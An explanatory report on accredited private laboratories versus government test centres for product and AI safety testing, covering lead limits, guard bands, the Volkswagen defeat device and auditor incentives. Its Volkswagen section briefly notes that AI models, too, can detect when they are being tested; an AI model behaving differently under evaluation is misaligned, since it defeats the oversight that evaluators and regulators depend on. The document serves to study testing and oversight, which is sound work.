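# Accredited Private Laboratories and Government Test Centres: Who Should Test Products and AI Models for Safety

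## The four kinds of tester and the words used for them

Product safety testing checks, usually in a laboratory, whether a product meets requirements written in advance. The manufacturer can do the testing, a private laboratory can do it for a fee, or the state can do it in its own test centre. The United States uses all three arrangements, sometimes for the same product. The same choice now arises for artificial intelligence (AI). The companies that build the most capable AI models test them before release, and some also let a few private organisations and government institutes test them.

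Testing is part of a wider activity called conformity assessment. ISO/IEC's *Conformity assessment* (2020), the vocabulary that two international standards bodies publish for the field, defines this as a demonstration that an object fulfils specified requirements. The object can be a toy, a service, a design, a person or an organisation.

### One toy, four testers

Somebody has to measure the lead in a painted toy car bound for American shops. The US Consumer Product Safety Commission's rule *Requirements Pertaining to Third Party Conformity Assessment Bodies* (2013) lists the limits as 0.009 percent by weight in the paint and 100 parts per million in the parts underneath.

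The most obvious tester is the manufacturer's own laboratory. A toy maker's chemists know the paint and can test the toy before anyone else, but they work for the company that wants to sell it. For many consumer goods, the law lets the manufacturer issue a certificate based on its own "reasonable testing program", without using an outside laboratory. But for children's products, a 2008 Act of Congress requires the manufacturer to send samples to a laboratory accepted by the US Consumer Product Safety Commission, and an ordinary factory laboratory does not qualify.

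A factory laboratory, owned by the manufacturer, can qualify if it is firewalled, meaning that rules protect its results from the manufacturer's influence. The Consumer Product Safety Commission grants this status to each laboratory by formal order, after finding that the laboratory would protect consumers at least as well as an independent one. The laboratory must immediately report any attempt to hide or influence a result, and its staff must be able to report such pressure to the Commission in confidence. Aviation has a related arrangement called delegation, in which a regulator grants its own checking powers to employees of the company it regulates. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) describes how Boeing employees represented the US aviation regulator in this way.

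Most toy makers have no firewalled laboratory and ordinarily use an accredited private one. Neither the manufacturer nor a government owns it, and an outside body has checked its competence and its safeguards against pressure, using ISO/IEC 17025, the international standard for testing laboratories. The toy maker sends samples to the laboratory, receives the results, and then signs the Children's Product Certificate itself.

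The fourth kind of tester is the government test centre, which the state owns and staffs. It may test products for a fee, as one laboratory among many. The Commission accepts such laboratories on five conditions, including that manufacturers are free to use another laboratory as far as practicable and that other authorities do not give the state laboratory's results extra weight. Alternatively, the test centre may belong to the regulator and test products on the regulator's behalf. *Vehicle and Fuel Emissions Testing* describes a laboratory of this kind, which the US Environmental Protection Agency runs to verify that vehicles meet emission standards.

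According to the regulation's text in LegalFix's *What are the types of third party conformity assessment bodies?*, a laboratory counts as the manufacturer's if the manufacturer owns at least 10 percent of it. It counts as governmental if a government owns at least 1 percent or employs even one member of its technical staff.

### Testing is one job among five

A test result is a number, which does not by itself show that a toy is safe, or even that it meets the rules. *ABC's of Conformity Assessment* (Carnahan and Phelps, 2018), a primer from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), distinguishes testing from the jobs around it, and different organisations can do each one.

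Before anyone can test, someone has to set a standard for what to measure, how to measure it, and what limit applies. Legislatures and regulators set standards, and so do private bodies that work by consensus among manufacturers, users and experts. A laboratory can apply a poor standard perfectly and still pass a dangerous product. Carnahan and Phelps give the example of a coffee pot standard that covers the electrical safety of the cord but not of the heating element, so a pot that electrocutes people could pass.

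After the test, someone has to state formally, based on the result, that the product meets the requirements. ISO/IEC's vocabulary calls this statement a declaration if the manufacturer issues it and a certification if it comes from a body independent of both manufacturer and user. By these definitions, the toy maker's Children's Product Certificate is a declaration, although it relies on another party's tests. Private companies, non-profit organisations, professional societies, trade associations, and federal and state governments all run certification programmes. Carnahan and Phelps reserve declarations mainly for cases where a faulty product would do little harm, or where the authorities can punish the seller and remove the product from the market.

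Accreditation is a formal statement that a laboratory is competent to run particular tests. An accreditation body visits the laboratory and examines its methods and staff, but not the products it tests. StandardsPortal's *U.S. Conformity Assessment System* lists several American accreditation bodies. Most are private, but the National Voluntary Laboratory Accreditation Program belongs to the government. At the top of the chain, the accreditors declare their own compliance with an international standard, and other accreditors review them.

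The remaining job is market surveillance, which means checking products after sale. For toys, the Commission watches shops and imports, and it can seek penalties and recalls. Private bodies can do this work too. For devices with a radio transmitter, such as mobile phones, the US communications regulator requires private certifiers to take samples from suppliers or the market, retest them and report every year. An earlier certificate does not protect a children's product that breaks the rules.

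### Accredited government laboratories, and other overlaps

Government laboratories can be accredited too, so a country does not have to choose between "accredited" and "government" testing. The EPA's vehicle laboratory holds ISO/IEC 17025 accreditation, and NIST, which runs the government's accreditation programme, accredits both public and private laboratories. Laboratories applying to test children's products must state whether they are independent, firewalled or governmental, and the regulation, as reproduced by CustomsMobile, requires the same accreditation of all three. A manufacturer's in-house laboratory can also be accredited, which allows the manufacturer to wait longer between the outside tests that the Commission requires.

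"Third-party" is not much clearer. ISO/IEC's vocabulary classifies testers by their interest in the product. The first party provides it, the second party has a user's interest in it, and the third party has neither connection. The vocabulary gives regulators who protect consumers as an example of a user's interest, which would make a regulator's own test centre a second party. American toy law, however, uses "third party" for government laboratories and for firewalled laboratories that belong to the manufacturer. ISO/IEC also warn against confusing the labels with the parties to a contract, so a laboratory can get all its income from manufacturers' fees and still count as a third party.

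It is more useful to ask who employs the tester, who pays, who chooses the tester, and who checks the tester's work. The usual answers for American products are as follows.

| Tester | Employer | Who pays | Who chooses the tester | Who checks the tester |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manufacturer's own laboratory | Manufacturer | Manufacturer | Manufacturer | Often nobody outside the company |
| Firewalled laboratory | Manufacturer or a company it controls | Manufacturer | Manufacturer | Accreditation body and regulator |
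| Accredited private laboratory | The laboratory's owners | Manufacturer | Manufacturer | Accreditation body, sometimes also the regulator |
| Government test centre, working for fees | The state | Manufacturer | Manufacturer | Accreditation body and regulator |
| Government test centre, working for the regulator | The state | The state, from taxes or fees | Regulator | The state, and an accreditation body if the centre has sought accreditation |

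In four of the five rows, the manufacturer both chooses the tester and pays for the test. Moving a test from a private laboratory to a state-owned one changes who employs the testers, but the manufacturer may still be the customer.

### Six criteria for judging a tester

Carnahan and Phelps hold that the quality of conformity assessment depends on a suitable standard and on the assessor's impartiality, consistency and competence. Comparing testers as different as a factory laboratory and a state institute requires a few more criteria. The full list is competence, independence, access, consistency, speed and accountability.

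Competence is the ability to get the right answer. Suppose the toy car has electroplated metal wheels, and the laboratory measures their lead with X-ray fluorescence, which determines a surface's composition from the X-rays it gives off. The rays barely penetrate metal, so the laboratory can easily miss lead beneath the plating. The Commission therefore does not accept this method for plated parts.

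ISO/IEC define independence as freedom from another organisation's control, and impartiality as objectivity about the outcome. A firewalled laboratory is not independent, but the firewall is meant to make it impartial. A private laboratory can be independent and still lack impartiality, because it wants repeat business from its customers.

Access means having the product and any confidential information needed to test it properly. For a toy, this mostly means having samples. The law requires the samples tested to match the toys on sale in every respect that matters, but the manufacturer submits them. Testing more complicated products also requires design documents and software that the manufacturer may not want to show anyone.

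A consistent tester gives the same product the same verdict on different days, and ideally another laboratory would reach that verdict too. This can be difficult even when testing for lead. One company that commented on the Commission's rule said that a chemical test of an uneven part can give different results depending on where the laboratory takes its sample. For X-ray measurements, the Commission addressed this problem by requiring readings from at least three places.

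Speed matters because slow testing can keep safe products from buyers or produce results only after the decision to sell has been made. Accountability concerns whether anyone finds out when the tester is wrong, and whether the tester faces consequences. For instance, the Commission can suspend or withdraw its acceptance of a laboratory.

No tester does best on all six criteria. The factory chemist has excellent access and no waiting time, but almost no independence.

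### AI models and the people who test them

An AI model is a computer system whose behaviour comes mostly from its weights, a very large set of numbers that its developer adjusts by training the model on data. Brundage and colleagues call a general-purpose model "frontier" if its performance is no more than a year behind the best available, so a model can leave the category without changing. An AI evaluation is a structured test of a model. Some evaluations measure what the model can do, such as finding weaknesses in computer networks. Others measure what it tends to do, such as whether it deceives people in certain situations. A third kind tests whether its safeguards hold when someone tries to get round them.

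Developers carry out many of these evaluations themselves, much as a toy maker tests its own paint. Brundage and colleagues, writing in January 2026, also name a small group of private evaluators, including METR, Apollo Research, SecureBio and Irregular, and two government bodies, the UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The private evaluators play the role that accredited laboratories play for toys, but Brundage and colleagues were still recommending that the field set up a programme to accredit auditors of frontier developers. Most evaluations took place under confidential contracts that each developer negotiated separately.

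### Black-box, grey-box and white-box access

A toy laboratory has the toy and can grind it to powder, but an AI evaluator usually gets a connection to a model that runs on the developer's computers, and can learn only what that connection allows. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) distinguish three levels of access in *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations*. With black-box access, the evaluator can send the model questions and read its outputs. Grey-box access adds a limited view of the inside, such as the probabilities the model assigned to possible next words, or some of its activations (the intermediate values it computes while producing an answer). With white-box access, which is full access, the evaluator can examine all the activations and retrain the model to see how its behaviour changes. In Brundage and colleagues' version, the evaluator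 also sees the weights and the architecture.

More access mainly reduces the risk that an evaluator misses something dangerous. If a model refuses to explain how to make a poison, a black-box evaluator may be unable to tell whether it lacks the information or has learned to refuse. Some developers help by supplying a version without refusals, or by showing the model's chain of thought, the reasoning text it produces before its answer. But deeper access can also leak the developer's secrets. For example, Charnock and colleagues note that word probabilities alone may let an outsider work out a model's size.

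Researchers do not yet agree on what these terms mean. Charnock and colleagues say a black-box evaluator may see the model's chain of thought, but Brundage and colleagues count this as grey-box access. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026), which covers investigations after an accident, uses "grey-box" for access to the logs and instructions available to a business that runs another company's model, but not to the model's internals. Readers can therefore learn little from a claim that an evaluator had grey-box access unless they are also told what the evaluator could see.

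Evaluators also need information and time, which Charnock and colleagues treat separately from the level of access. A developer may or may not tell an evaluator how it trained the model and what its own tests found. The time allowed ranges from none before release to more than 20 working days. Apollo Research and the UK institute had less than a week for Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic released in 2025.

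## How a product standard becomes a test result and a certificate

The steps from a product standard to a certificate are much the same whichever kind of laboratory does the testing. Someone picks a sample, a laboratory measures it, and a decision rule turns the measurement into a pass or a fail. The manufacturer or a certifier then states in writing that the product meets the standard, and in some schemes an inspector continues to visit the factory.

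Two American schemes show the steps in detail. The painted toy car falls under the Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC). An electric drill for a workshop falls under the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), the federal regulator of workplace safety. For the drill, unlike the toy, a private laboratory such as UL both tests and certifies the product.

### Setting the limit and the method

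Lead damages children's brains, so the toy car's parts are limited to 100 parts per million (ppm) of lead. A limit needs a test method, because different instruments measure different things. The legal limit for lead in paint is a percentage by weight, but some X-ray measurements give micrograms of lead per square centimetre. Converting between them requires the paint's density and thickness, and testers generally know neither, as CPSC pointed out to a company that favoured handheld instruments.

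CPSC therefore specifies the methods as well. In the chemical test for lead, the laboratory makes the material as uniform as it can, for instance by grinding it, and then takes a sample of 30 to 100 milligrams. It dissolves the sample and heats it in a plasma, a gas so hot that the instrument can identify each element by the light it emits or by its mass.

OSHA writes no product standards for the drill and relies on private standards bodies. eCFR's *Definition and requirements for a nationally recognized testing laboratory* requires a standard to provide adequate safety, keep up with national installation codes, and come from a process open to industry, experts, users, consumers and government. Safety standards designated by ANSI or ASTM, two private American standards organisations, qualify without having to meet those conditions. A laboratory may change a standard's pass-fail criteria if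 it notifies the Labor Department, certifies that the new version is at least as effective, and supplies the supporting data. The laboratory decides first whether the new version is effective enough, and OSHA can then refuse the change.

### Choosing what to test

However good its instruments, a laboratory can find lead only in the samples it receives. CPSC describes ten supposedly identical necklaces, of which eight had no detectable lead in the clasp and two had many hundreds of parts per million. If a fifth of a large batch is bad in this way, a laboratory that tests one necklace has an 80 percent chance of missing the problem, and one that tests three still has a 51 percent chance (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8). In CPSC's experience, when a product fails a chemical limit, the cause is usually real variation between parts rather than measurement error.

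Factories sometimes deliberately supply good pieces for testing, then switch to materials that break the rules. CPSC warns importers about these "golden samples". The main defence is retesting. According to CPSC's *Third Party Testing Guidance*, the manufacturer must have the product retested after any material change, and periodically for as long as production continues. CPSC also advises importers to test more often the less they know about their factory.

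To reduce testing costs, CPSC lets laboratories combine several paints in one test under certain conditions. The conditions matter because a mixture can meet the 90 ppm lead limit for paint even when one of the paints in it does not. For example, an equal mixture of four lead-free paints and one containing 400 ppm of lead averages 80 ppm.

### What a laboratory has to prove

CPSC accepts laboratories separately for each test. A laboratory may be accepted to test for lead in paint but not for small parts that a child could choke on, so a toy maker may need more than one laboratory. Each acceptance requires accreditation to ISO/IEC 17025, which applies to laboratories of any size (ISO, 2017).

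The laboratory must show an assessor that its methods suit their purpose and that it can trace the calibration of its instruments to recognised measurement standards. It must authorise specific people for specific tasks, including declaring a pass or a fail. It must identify and address threats to its impartiality. It must also estimate the uncertainty of its measurements, usually as a standard uncertainty, the standard deviation of the values that the true quantity could reasonably have, given the reading.

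An assessor who reads procedures and watches a few tests may still miss a laboratory that gets wrong answers. Proficiency testing checks the answers themselves. An organiser sends portions of the same material to many laboratories and compares each result with an assigned value, which may come from a reference laboratory or from the participants' combined results. The usual score is

z = (reported value − assigned value) / standard deviation

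where the standard deviation is the spread that the organiser considers acceptable for this test. Suppose the material is a powdered plastic with an assigned value of 80 ppm of lead, and the standard deviation is 5. A laboratory that reports 78 scores −0.4, which is fine. One that reports 68 scores −2.4. By convention, scores between −2 and 2 are satisfactory, scores from there to 3 in either direction are a warning, and anything further out means that the laboratory must find out what went wrong.

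A proficiency test score shows how well a laboratory can measure, which may be better than its routine work, because participants normally know which sample came from the organiser and can assign it to their best chemist.

### Turning 96 parts per million into a pass or a fail

Suppose a laboratory measures lead in the toy car's body and gets 96 ppm, with a standard uncertainty of 3 ppm. The limit is 100 ppm. Under the rule called simple acceptance, the laboratory compares the reading directly with the limit, so the toy passes.

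The true value may still be over 100. Suppose measurement errors follow a normal distribution (the bell curve) and nobody knows anything else about the toy's lead content. The limit is (100 − 96) / 3 = 1.33 standard uncertainties above the reading, and about 9 percent of a normal distribution lies beyond that point, so the toy has passed with about a 9 percent chance of exceeding the legal limit. A toy with a reading of exactly 100 would also pass, with a 50 percent chance of exceeding it. Prior information can change these figures a great deal. If years of tests show that this supplier's plastic almost never contains more than 20 ppm, measurement error becomes a more likely explanation for a high reading.

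A laboratory can reduce the risk with a guard band. ILAC's *Guidelines on Decision Rules and Statements of Conformity* (2019), written by what was then the international association of laboratory accreditors, defines this as the gap between the legal limit and a separate limit for accepting readings. Laboratories often set the guard band at twice the standard uncertainty, which makes it 6 ppm here. The toy then passes only if the reading is 94 ppm or lower, so a reading of 96 fails. Even at 94, there is about a 2 percent chance that the toy is over the legal limit.

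| Decision rule | Highest reading that passes | Verdict on 96 ppm | Chance that a toy at the highest passing reading exceeds 100 ppm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple acceptance | 100 ppm | Pass | 50% |
| Guard band of 6 ppm | 94 ppm | Fail | About 2% |

The drawback of the guard band is that it rejects a toy that is about 91 percent likely to be legal. The manufacturer can sometimes avoid this by paying for a more precise measurement. If another laboratory also reads 96 but has a standard uncertainty of 1 ppm, the guard band shrinks to 2 ppm and the toy passes. Guard bands therefore give manufacturers a reason to want precise laboratories, which simple acceptance does not. But the same toy can also pass in one laboratory and fail in another. ILAC notes that regulators often prevent this by limiting the error allowed in laboratory equipment or by setting one guard band for everybody.

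Anti-doping laboratories use a fixed guard band, but they add it to the limit instead of subtracting it, so an athlete whose reading is slightly over the limit gets the benefit of the doubt. A guard band below the lead limit protects the child instead. The statistics are the same in both cases, so somebody has to decide who should bear the consequences of an error.

ISO/IEC 17025 leaves the choice of decision rule largely to the customer. Unless the product standard already contains a rule, the laboratory must agree one with the customer, and ILAC expects them to do this before the measurement. ILAC reasons that whoever receives the verdict specifies the rule and so takes the risk. This makes sense for a factory checking steel rods it is about to use, but much less for the toy, because the customer is the manufacturer, who would like a pass, and the risk falls on a child. CPSC's advice to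 small businesses partly addresses this problem. If a laboratory reports 90 ppm with an uncertainty of 20 ppm, CPSC tells the manufacturer that it may need to test more samples or may be unable to certify the product, because the sum of 110 ppm exceeds the limit.

Accreditors disagree about whether simple acceptance is an adequate decision rule. ILAC lists it among the decision rules. An appendix to *Decision rules and statements of conformity* (2023), published by the British national accreditation body UKAS, argues that simple acceptance criteria cannot define a valid rule on their own. UKAS seems to be right, because ISO/IEC 17025 defines a decision rule as one that describes how uncertainty is accounted for in the verdict, and simply comparing a result with the limit leaves uncertainty out. Simple acceptance becomes defensible once a maximum allowable uncertainty is also set.

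Guard bands do not protect against a laboratory that is consistently wrong. The laboratory that scored −2.4 in the proficiency test read 12 ppm too low. If it makes the same error every day, it will read 93 ppm for a toy that contains 105 ppm, and the toy will pass under either rule.

### The certificate, the mark and the factory visit

After the toy passes, its manufacturer or importer signs the Children's Product Certificate. CPSC has accepted more than 600 laboratories worldwide to do this testing. From 8 July 2026, it requires importers of most regulated consumer products to file their certificates electronically with US customs. No independent certifier reviews the test report before the toy goes on sale. After that, the scheme relies on repeat tests and CPSC's checks of shops and imports.

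An organisation must certify the drill. OSHA's rules once required or implied that only Underwriters Laboratories (now UL) and Factory Mutual could certify equipment for workplaces. OSHA records that other laboratories complained that they were losing business, and in 1988 the agency opened the work to any organisation that met its criteria. It calls successful applicants Nationally Recognized Testing Laboratories, and they include both UL and Factory Mutual.

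A recognised laboratory must be able to test the equipment properly and must be completely independent of the products' manufacturers, sellers and the employers who use them. It needs procedures for producing unbiased reports and handling complaints. It must also inspect production at the factory, to the extent the product requires, and check in the field that nobody is misusing its mark. These inspections and checks give some protection that a single test cannot against golden samples, which are units specially prepared or selected to pass.

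OSHA examines each applicant's documents, generally visits its premises, and publishes a preliminary finding for 30 days of public comment before deciding whether to recognise the laboratory. Recognition lasts five years, with audits during that time, and the laboratory pays OSHA's full costs. According to OSHA's *Frequently Asked Questions for NRTLs and NRTL Applicants*, the agency considers all laboratories recognised for a standard to be capable of applying it and does not rank them, which leaves manufacturers free to shop around.

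A manufacturer whose drill passes may put the laboratory's registered mark on it. OSHA requires approval by a recognised laboratory for 39 types of product. It has authority over employers but not manufacturers, so its inspectors look for the mark on equipment in workplaces, and an employer who uses unapproved equipment can face a penalty. Manufacturers seek certification because their customers need it.

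The same rules also allow public and in-house testing. If no recognised laboratory covers a kind of electrical installation, another federal agency or a local authority that enforces the electrical code can inspect it. For equipment custom-made for one customer, the manufacturer can use its own test data to determine that the equipment is safe, and the employer must keep that data available to OSHA.

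ISO/IEC 17065 is the international standard for bodies that certify products, processes and services. According to DIN, the German standards body, it covers their competence, consistent operation and impartiality. A certifier may not design or manufacture the products it certifies. Someone who did not carry out the evaluation must review the evidence and decide on the certificate. If a certifier allows its mark to stay on a product that is still being made, it must keep checking that product. OSHA has its own criteria but is considering bringing its policies closer to ISO/IEC 17025 and 17065. ISO/IEC 17065 is under revision, and DIN (2026) opened the final draft for public comment until 28 October 2026.

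### Accreditors and mutual recognition

Someone also has to check the accreditors. *Growing Use of Third Parties to Certify Health and Safety Compliance* (Greenhaw, 2013) describes a US scheme with a particularly long chain of checks. To limit formaldehyde from plywood and similar boards, the EPA proposed to approve accreditation bodies, which would accredit private certifiers, which would check the factories. California ran a similar programme without accreditation bodies and approved the certifiers directly. The EPA argued that internationally recognised accreditors would make the process uniform worldwide, which matters because many of the products are imported. But each extra layer also puts the regulator further from the factories.

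ISO/IEC 17011, the standard for accreditors, requires them to be competent and impartial themselves, to assess laboratories and certifiers with suitable experts, and to keep assessing them after the first accreditation. Accreditors also review each other through peer evaluation, in which they examine how a fellow accreditor works and watch its assessors on the job. An accreditor that passes can join an arrangement whose members treat each other's accreditations as equivalent. According to the Hong Kong accreditation service, HKAS, its partners recognise reports that carry its endorsement as being as technically valid as their own.

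Until the end of 2025, ILAC handled laboratories and inspection bodies, and the International Accreditation Forum (IAF) handled certifiers. On 1 January 2026, Global Accreditation Cooperation Incorporated (Global ACI) took over from both. Its *Specifying the Use of Global Accreditation Cooperation Incorporated Accreditation* (2026), an April letter to regulators, reports that most former ILAC and IAF members had already moved to Global ACI and that existing accreditations remained valid. In the letter, Global ACI asks regulators to replace references to the old arrangements in their rules. ILAC and IAF marks may stay in use until about January 2029. European Accreditation, the regional body for Europe, counts eleven kinds of work under the new arrangement, including testing, calibration and inspection.

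Mutual recognition can save the toy maker a second test, because authorities elsewhere can trust the lead measurement from a laboratory near the factory. They may still reach a different verdict if their country has a lower limit or requires a different method. They can also require their own approvals. For example, OSHA does not accept the European CE mark, by which a manufacturer declares that a product meets EU requirements, so the drill still needs the mark of an OSHA-recognised laboratory. OSHA allows these laboratories to accept each other's results but does not require it, treating it as a business decision.

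### Volkswagen and the predictable test

Unlike the toy, Volkswagen's diesel cars could detect when they were being tested, and they passed official emissions tests for years while polluting heavily on the road.

Every car sold in the United States needs a certificate of conformity from the EPA, and manufacturers must certify that their cars will meet the emission standards, according to the California Air Resources Board's *EPA, California Notify Volkswagen of Clean Air Act Violations*. In the laboratory, a car runs on rollers through a published schedule of speeds while instruments analyse its exhaust. The fixed schedule makes results comparable between cars and laboratories, and it also lets manufacturers know in advance exactly how their cars will be tested.

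Volkswagen's software used signals such as steering-wheel position, speed and air pressure to detect when a car was being tested on rollers. During the test, it ran the full controls on nitrogen oxides, gases that irritate the lungs and help form smog. In normal driving it reduced those controls, and emissions rose to as much as 40 times the standard, according to EPA's *Learn About Volkswagen Violations*. The law calls such software a defeat device and prohibits it. Nearly half a million cars in the US were involved, with emissions between 10 and 40 times the standard, according to Yacobucci (2015), a report for the research service of the US Congress.

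In Europe, by contrast, a national authority approved each type of car, often after tests by a private technical service. Volkswagen's diesels passed there too, using similar software. A competent, honest laboratory running the official schedule would have measured low emissions and reported them correctly, whether it belonged to Volkswagen, a private company or the state. The tests were unreliable because the cars' software could detect them, which is also a growing problem with AI models.

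Researchers found the difference in 2014, when a team at West Virginia University, working with the International Council on Clean Transportation, a non-profit research organisation, used portable analysers to measure diesel cars' exhaust on ordinary roads. DieselNet's *US EPA, California notify Volkswagen of Clean Air Act violations* reports elevated nitrogen oxide emissions from Volkswagens with two different exhaust-cleaning technologies, so a fault in one kind of device could not explain the results. The road measurements did not reveal the software, but they prompted the EPA and California to run further tests. The regulators refused to approve the 2016 diesel models until Volkswagen could explain the emissions. Volkswagen then admitted what it had done, and on 18 September 2015 the EPA issued a formal notice of violation.

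A week later the EPA wrote to all car manufacturers that its own checks would now include evaluations designed to find defeat devices, according to The Auto Channel's *EPA Update on Recent Volkswagen Announcement* (2015). It could now test cars under driving conditions that the manufacturers would not know in advance. The European Union made on-road measurement with portable analysers part of the approval of new car types from September 2017. At first it let a car emit up to 2.1 times the laboratory limit for nitrogen oxides on the road, and later up to 1.43 times. The remaining margin was meant to cover the error of the portable instruments. It works like a guard band on the manufacturer's side of the limit, because a car passes when the measurement is in doubt.

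## Conflicts of interest when the manufacturer pays the laboratory

Volkswagen deceived its testers, but a laboratory can also knowingly report a wrong result, because the manufacturer that wants a pass chooses the laboratory, pays it, and can take next year's work elsewhere. The toy maker's laboratory and the drill maker's certifier are both in this position, and so are most financial auditors. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) say in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* that the audited company hires its own auditor in every auditing market they know of.

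### When shading a result pays

Suppose the toy car fails its lead test and the laboratory considers reporting a pass. In purely financial terms, this pays if

V > p × L

where V is the value of the business that the laboratory would lose by reporting the fail, p is the chance that someone finds out about the false pass, and L is what the laboratory would lose if they did, including fines, damages, its accreditation and other clients.

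In an invented example, a toy maker brings a laboratory $20,000 in profit a year and would stay for another five years, so keeping its business is worth $100,000. Getting caught lying about a test result would cost the laboratory $2 million, but the chance is only 2 percent, so the expected loss is $40,000. Lying to keep the customer therefore gains the laboratory $60,000 on average.

The laboratory's financial incentive depends heavily on whether a client would leave over a failed test. If only one client in ten did, reporting the failure would cost the laboratory $10,000 on average, and it would be better off financially reporting it than hiding it.

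Each remedy changes a different part of the inequality. If an outside body assigns the laboratory and pays it a flat fee, a pass no longer wins future business, so V falls to whatever the manufacturer will offer as a bribe. Back-checks, in which a second party repeats some of the measurements, raise p. At a 20 percent chance of detection, the expected loss in the example rises to $400,000. Better pay can raise L, because a laboratory with profitable work has more to lose, but this has no effect if nobody checks.

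The inequality leaves out conscience, and many chemists would refuse to falsify a result at any price. It also leaves out self-deception. Duflo and colleagues cite work by the psychologist Max Bazerman and others, who argue that auditors deeply involved in their clients' interests find it psychologically impossible to stay impartial. These auditors do not weigh p against L, so a bigger fine might not change what they report.

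### Laboratory shopping

Even if every laboratory is honest, a manufacturer can get a false pass by trying laboratories in turn until one passes the product, then showing the regulator only that report. If each laboratory independently has a 10 percent chance of wrongly passing a bad product, the chance that at least one of five will pass it is 1 − 0.9⁵, or about 41 percent. With ten laboratories, the chance rises to about 65 percent.

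Even a careful laboratory can have an error rate of about 0.1. If a toy contains 104 parts per million of lead, the limit is 100, and each laboratory's standard uncertainty is 3, then each laboratory has about a 9 percent chance of passing the toy under simple acceptance. With a guard band of 6 parts per million, the reading has to be 94 or lower, which happens about four times in 10,000. Five attempts then give the manufacturer only about a 0.2 percent chance of a pass. Guard bands therefore also protect against shopping among laboratories, provided the errors vary at random from one laboratory to the next.

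If all the laboratories use the same flawed method, they will tend to make the same mistake, so the manufacturer gains little by trying a second one. If one laboratory is known to be lenient, the manufacturer can go there first, and the laboratory's reputation for leniency then brings it business.

Regulators could require laboratories to send them every test result, including fails, so that they can see when a manufacturer has made repeated attempts to pass. They cannot simply ban second opinions, because some fails are mistakes and manufacturers need a way to correct them.

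### The Gujarat experiment

The best evidence on these incentives comes from factories in the Indian state of Gujarat. 3ie's *Using evidence to improve pollution regulation in India* (2019) recounts that farmers there sued the state government in 1995 for failing to stop factories from dumping waste into an irrigation canal. The High Court then required heavily polluting plants to have an annual outside audit. The auditor visited three times a year, measured pollutants in the plant's air and water emissions, and reported to the state regulator, the Gujarat Pollution Control Board.

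The plant chose and paid the auditor. As safeguards, auditors had to renew their certificate with the regulator every two years, could not audit the same plant more than three years running, and could lose their certification for false reports. But nobody trusted the audits, including the auditors. Plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees for an audit, while a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common type, cost around 40,000, so many auditors were presumably not taking all the measurements they reported.

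Duflo and colleagues worked with the regulator to try something else. Their sample was all 473 plants in two industrial regions that they judged subject to the audit rule. They randomly put 233 plants under a reformed system for 2009 and 2010, and left the other 240 under the ordinary one. The reform had four parts:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random.
- Auditors received a flat 45,000 rupees from a central pool, enough to cover the work and a small profit.
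- Engineering colleges repeated a random 20 percent of the auditors' readings, without warning and usually within a couple of weeks. Auditors knew the odds, but not which readings the colleges would check.
- In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the back-checks. The most accurate half received 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000, and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

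Late in the second year, the colleges also made surprise back-checks at some plants in the ordinary system. The researchers could then compare the auditors' reports with the colleges' own measurements, taken at the same plants soon afterwards, which is rare in studies of auditing.

The ordinary auditors reported that 93 percent of plants met the limit for particulates, the fine solid matter in smoke, and 73 percent of their readings fell in a narrow band between three-quarters of the limit and the limit itself. The back-checks found only 19 percent of plants in that band and 59 percent over the limit. The auditors had apparently been writing down numbers that were low enough to comply but not low enough to look suspicious. They also missed some very clean plants, probably because making up a typical reading cost less than taking a real one.

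In the ordinary system, 56 percent of back-check readings across all pollutants met the limit. The share of auditors' readings that met it was 29 percentage points higher, and Duflo and colleagues treat this gap as false reports of compliance. Under the reform, the gap shrank by 23 points, or about 80 percent.

Some audit firms worked under both systems at once, nine in the first year and 15 in the second. The same firm was 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading as compliant at plants under the reformed system than at ordinary plants. This makes it hard to attribute the reform's effect to better auditors joining or to a few bad firms. When the researchers also used back-checks to allow for real differences in pollution, the same-firm comparison found a difference in the same direction, but it was too imprecise to be conclusive.

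The reform did not end false reporting. At reformed plants, 39 percent of particulate readings still fell in the suspicious band, compared with 14 percent in the back-checks.

### What happened to the pollution

Plants under the reformed system also polluted less. About six months after the last audits, their average pollutant concentrations were 0.21 standard deviations lower than those at ordinary plants. J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution* reports this as a 28 percent reduction. Most of the reduction was in water pollution. The change in air pollution was small and could have been due to chance.

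The reduction came almost entirely from the dirtiest plants, and the share of readings within the limits barely changed. This fits how the regulator punished violations. Plants more than ten times over the limit faced a closure warning or had their utilities cut off in over 70 percent of cases, compared with less than 10 percent for plants up to one and a half times over. An accurate audit therefore exposed mainly the worst polluters to these penalties. The size of the average effect also depends on a few control plants with extreme readings. When Duflo and colleagues capped the top 1 percent of readings, the estimate fell to 0.11 standard deviations, although they had reasons to think the extreme readings were real.

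The same project tested another remedy, more government inspections. *Truth-telling by third-party audits and the response of polluting firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports a preliminary result that doubling inspections from about two to four a year produced more citations but no significant fall in pollution. The paper's explanation is that an inspection was still several steps away from a penalty.

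### Why nobody knows which part of the reform worked

Every treated plant got the whole package, so the experiment cannot show how much each part contributed. Duflo and colleagues had too few plants to test the parts separately. They also argue that some parts would have little effect alone, for the reasons in this table.

| Part of the reform | Effect on the inequality | Problem if used alone |
|---|---|---|
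| Random assignment | Lowers V, because a lenient auditor wins no extra clients | The price may not cover the cost of measuring |
| Flat fee from a pool | Lowers V, because pay does not depend on the result | Plants can still choose a lenient auditor |
| Back-checks | Raise p | A reputation for leniency still brings in clients |
| Pay for accuracy | Raises L | Needs back-checks to measure accuracy |

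Two comparisons hint at the effects of individual parts of the reform. Reported pollution at treated plants had been drifting down, then jumped by about a quarter of a standard deviation just as the accuracy bonus began, which suggests that the bonus made auditors more truthful. In the ordinary system, auditors became more accurate soon after a client was back-checked, perhaps because they realised it could happen again. Neither comparison was randomised, so something else could explain the changes.

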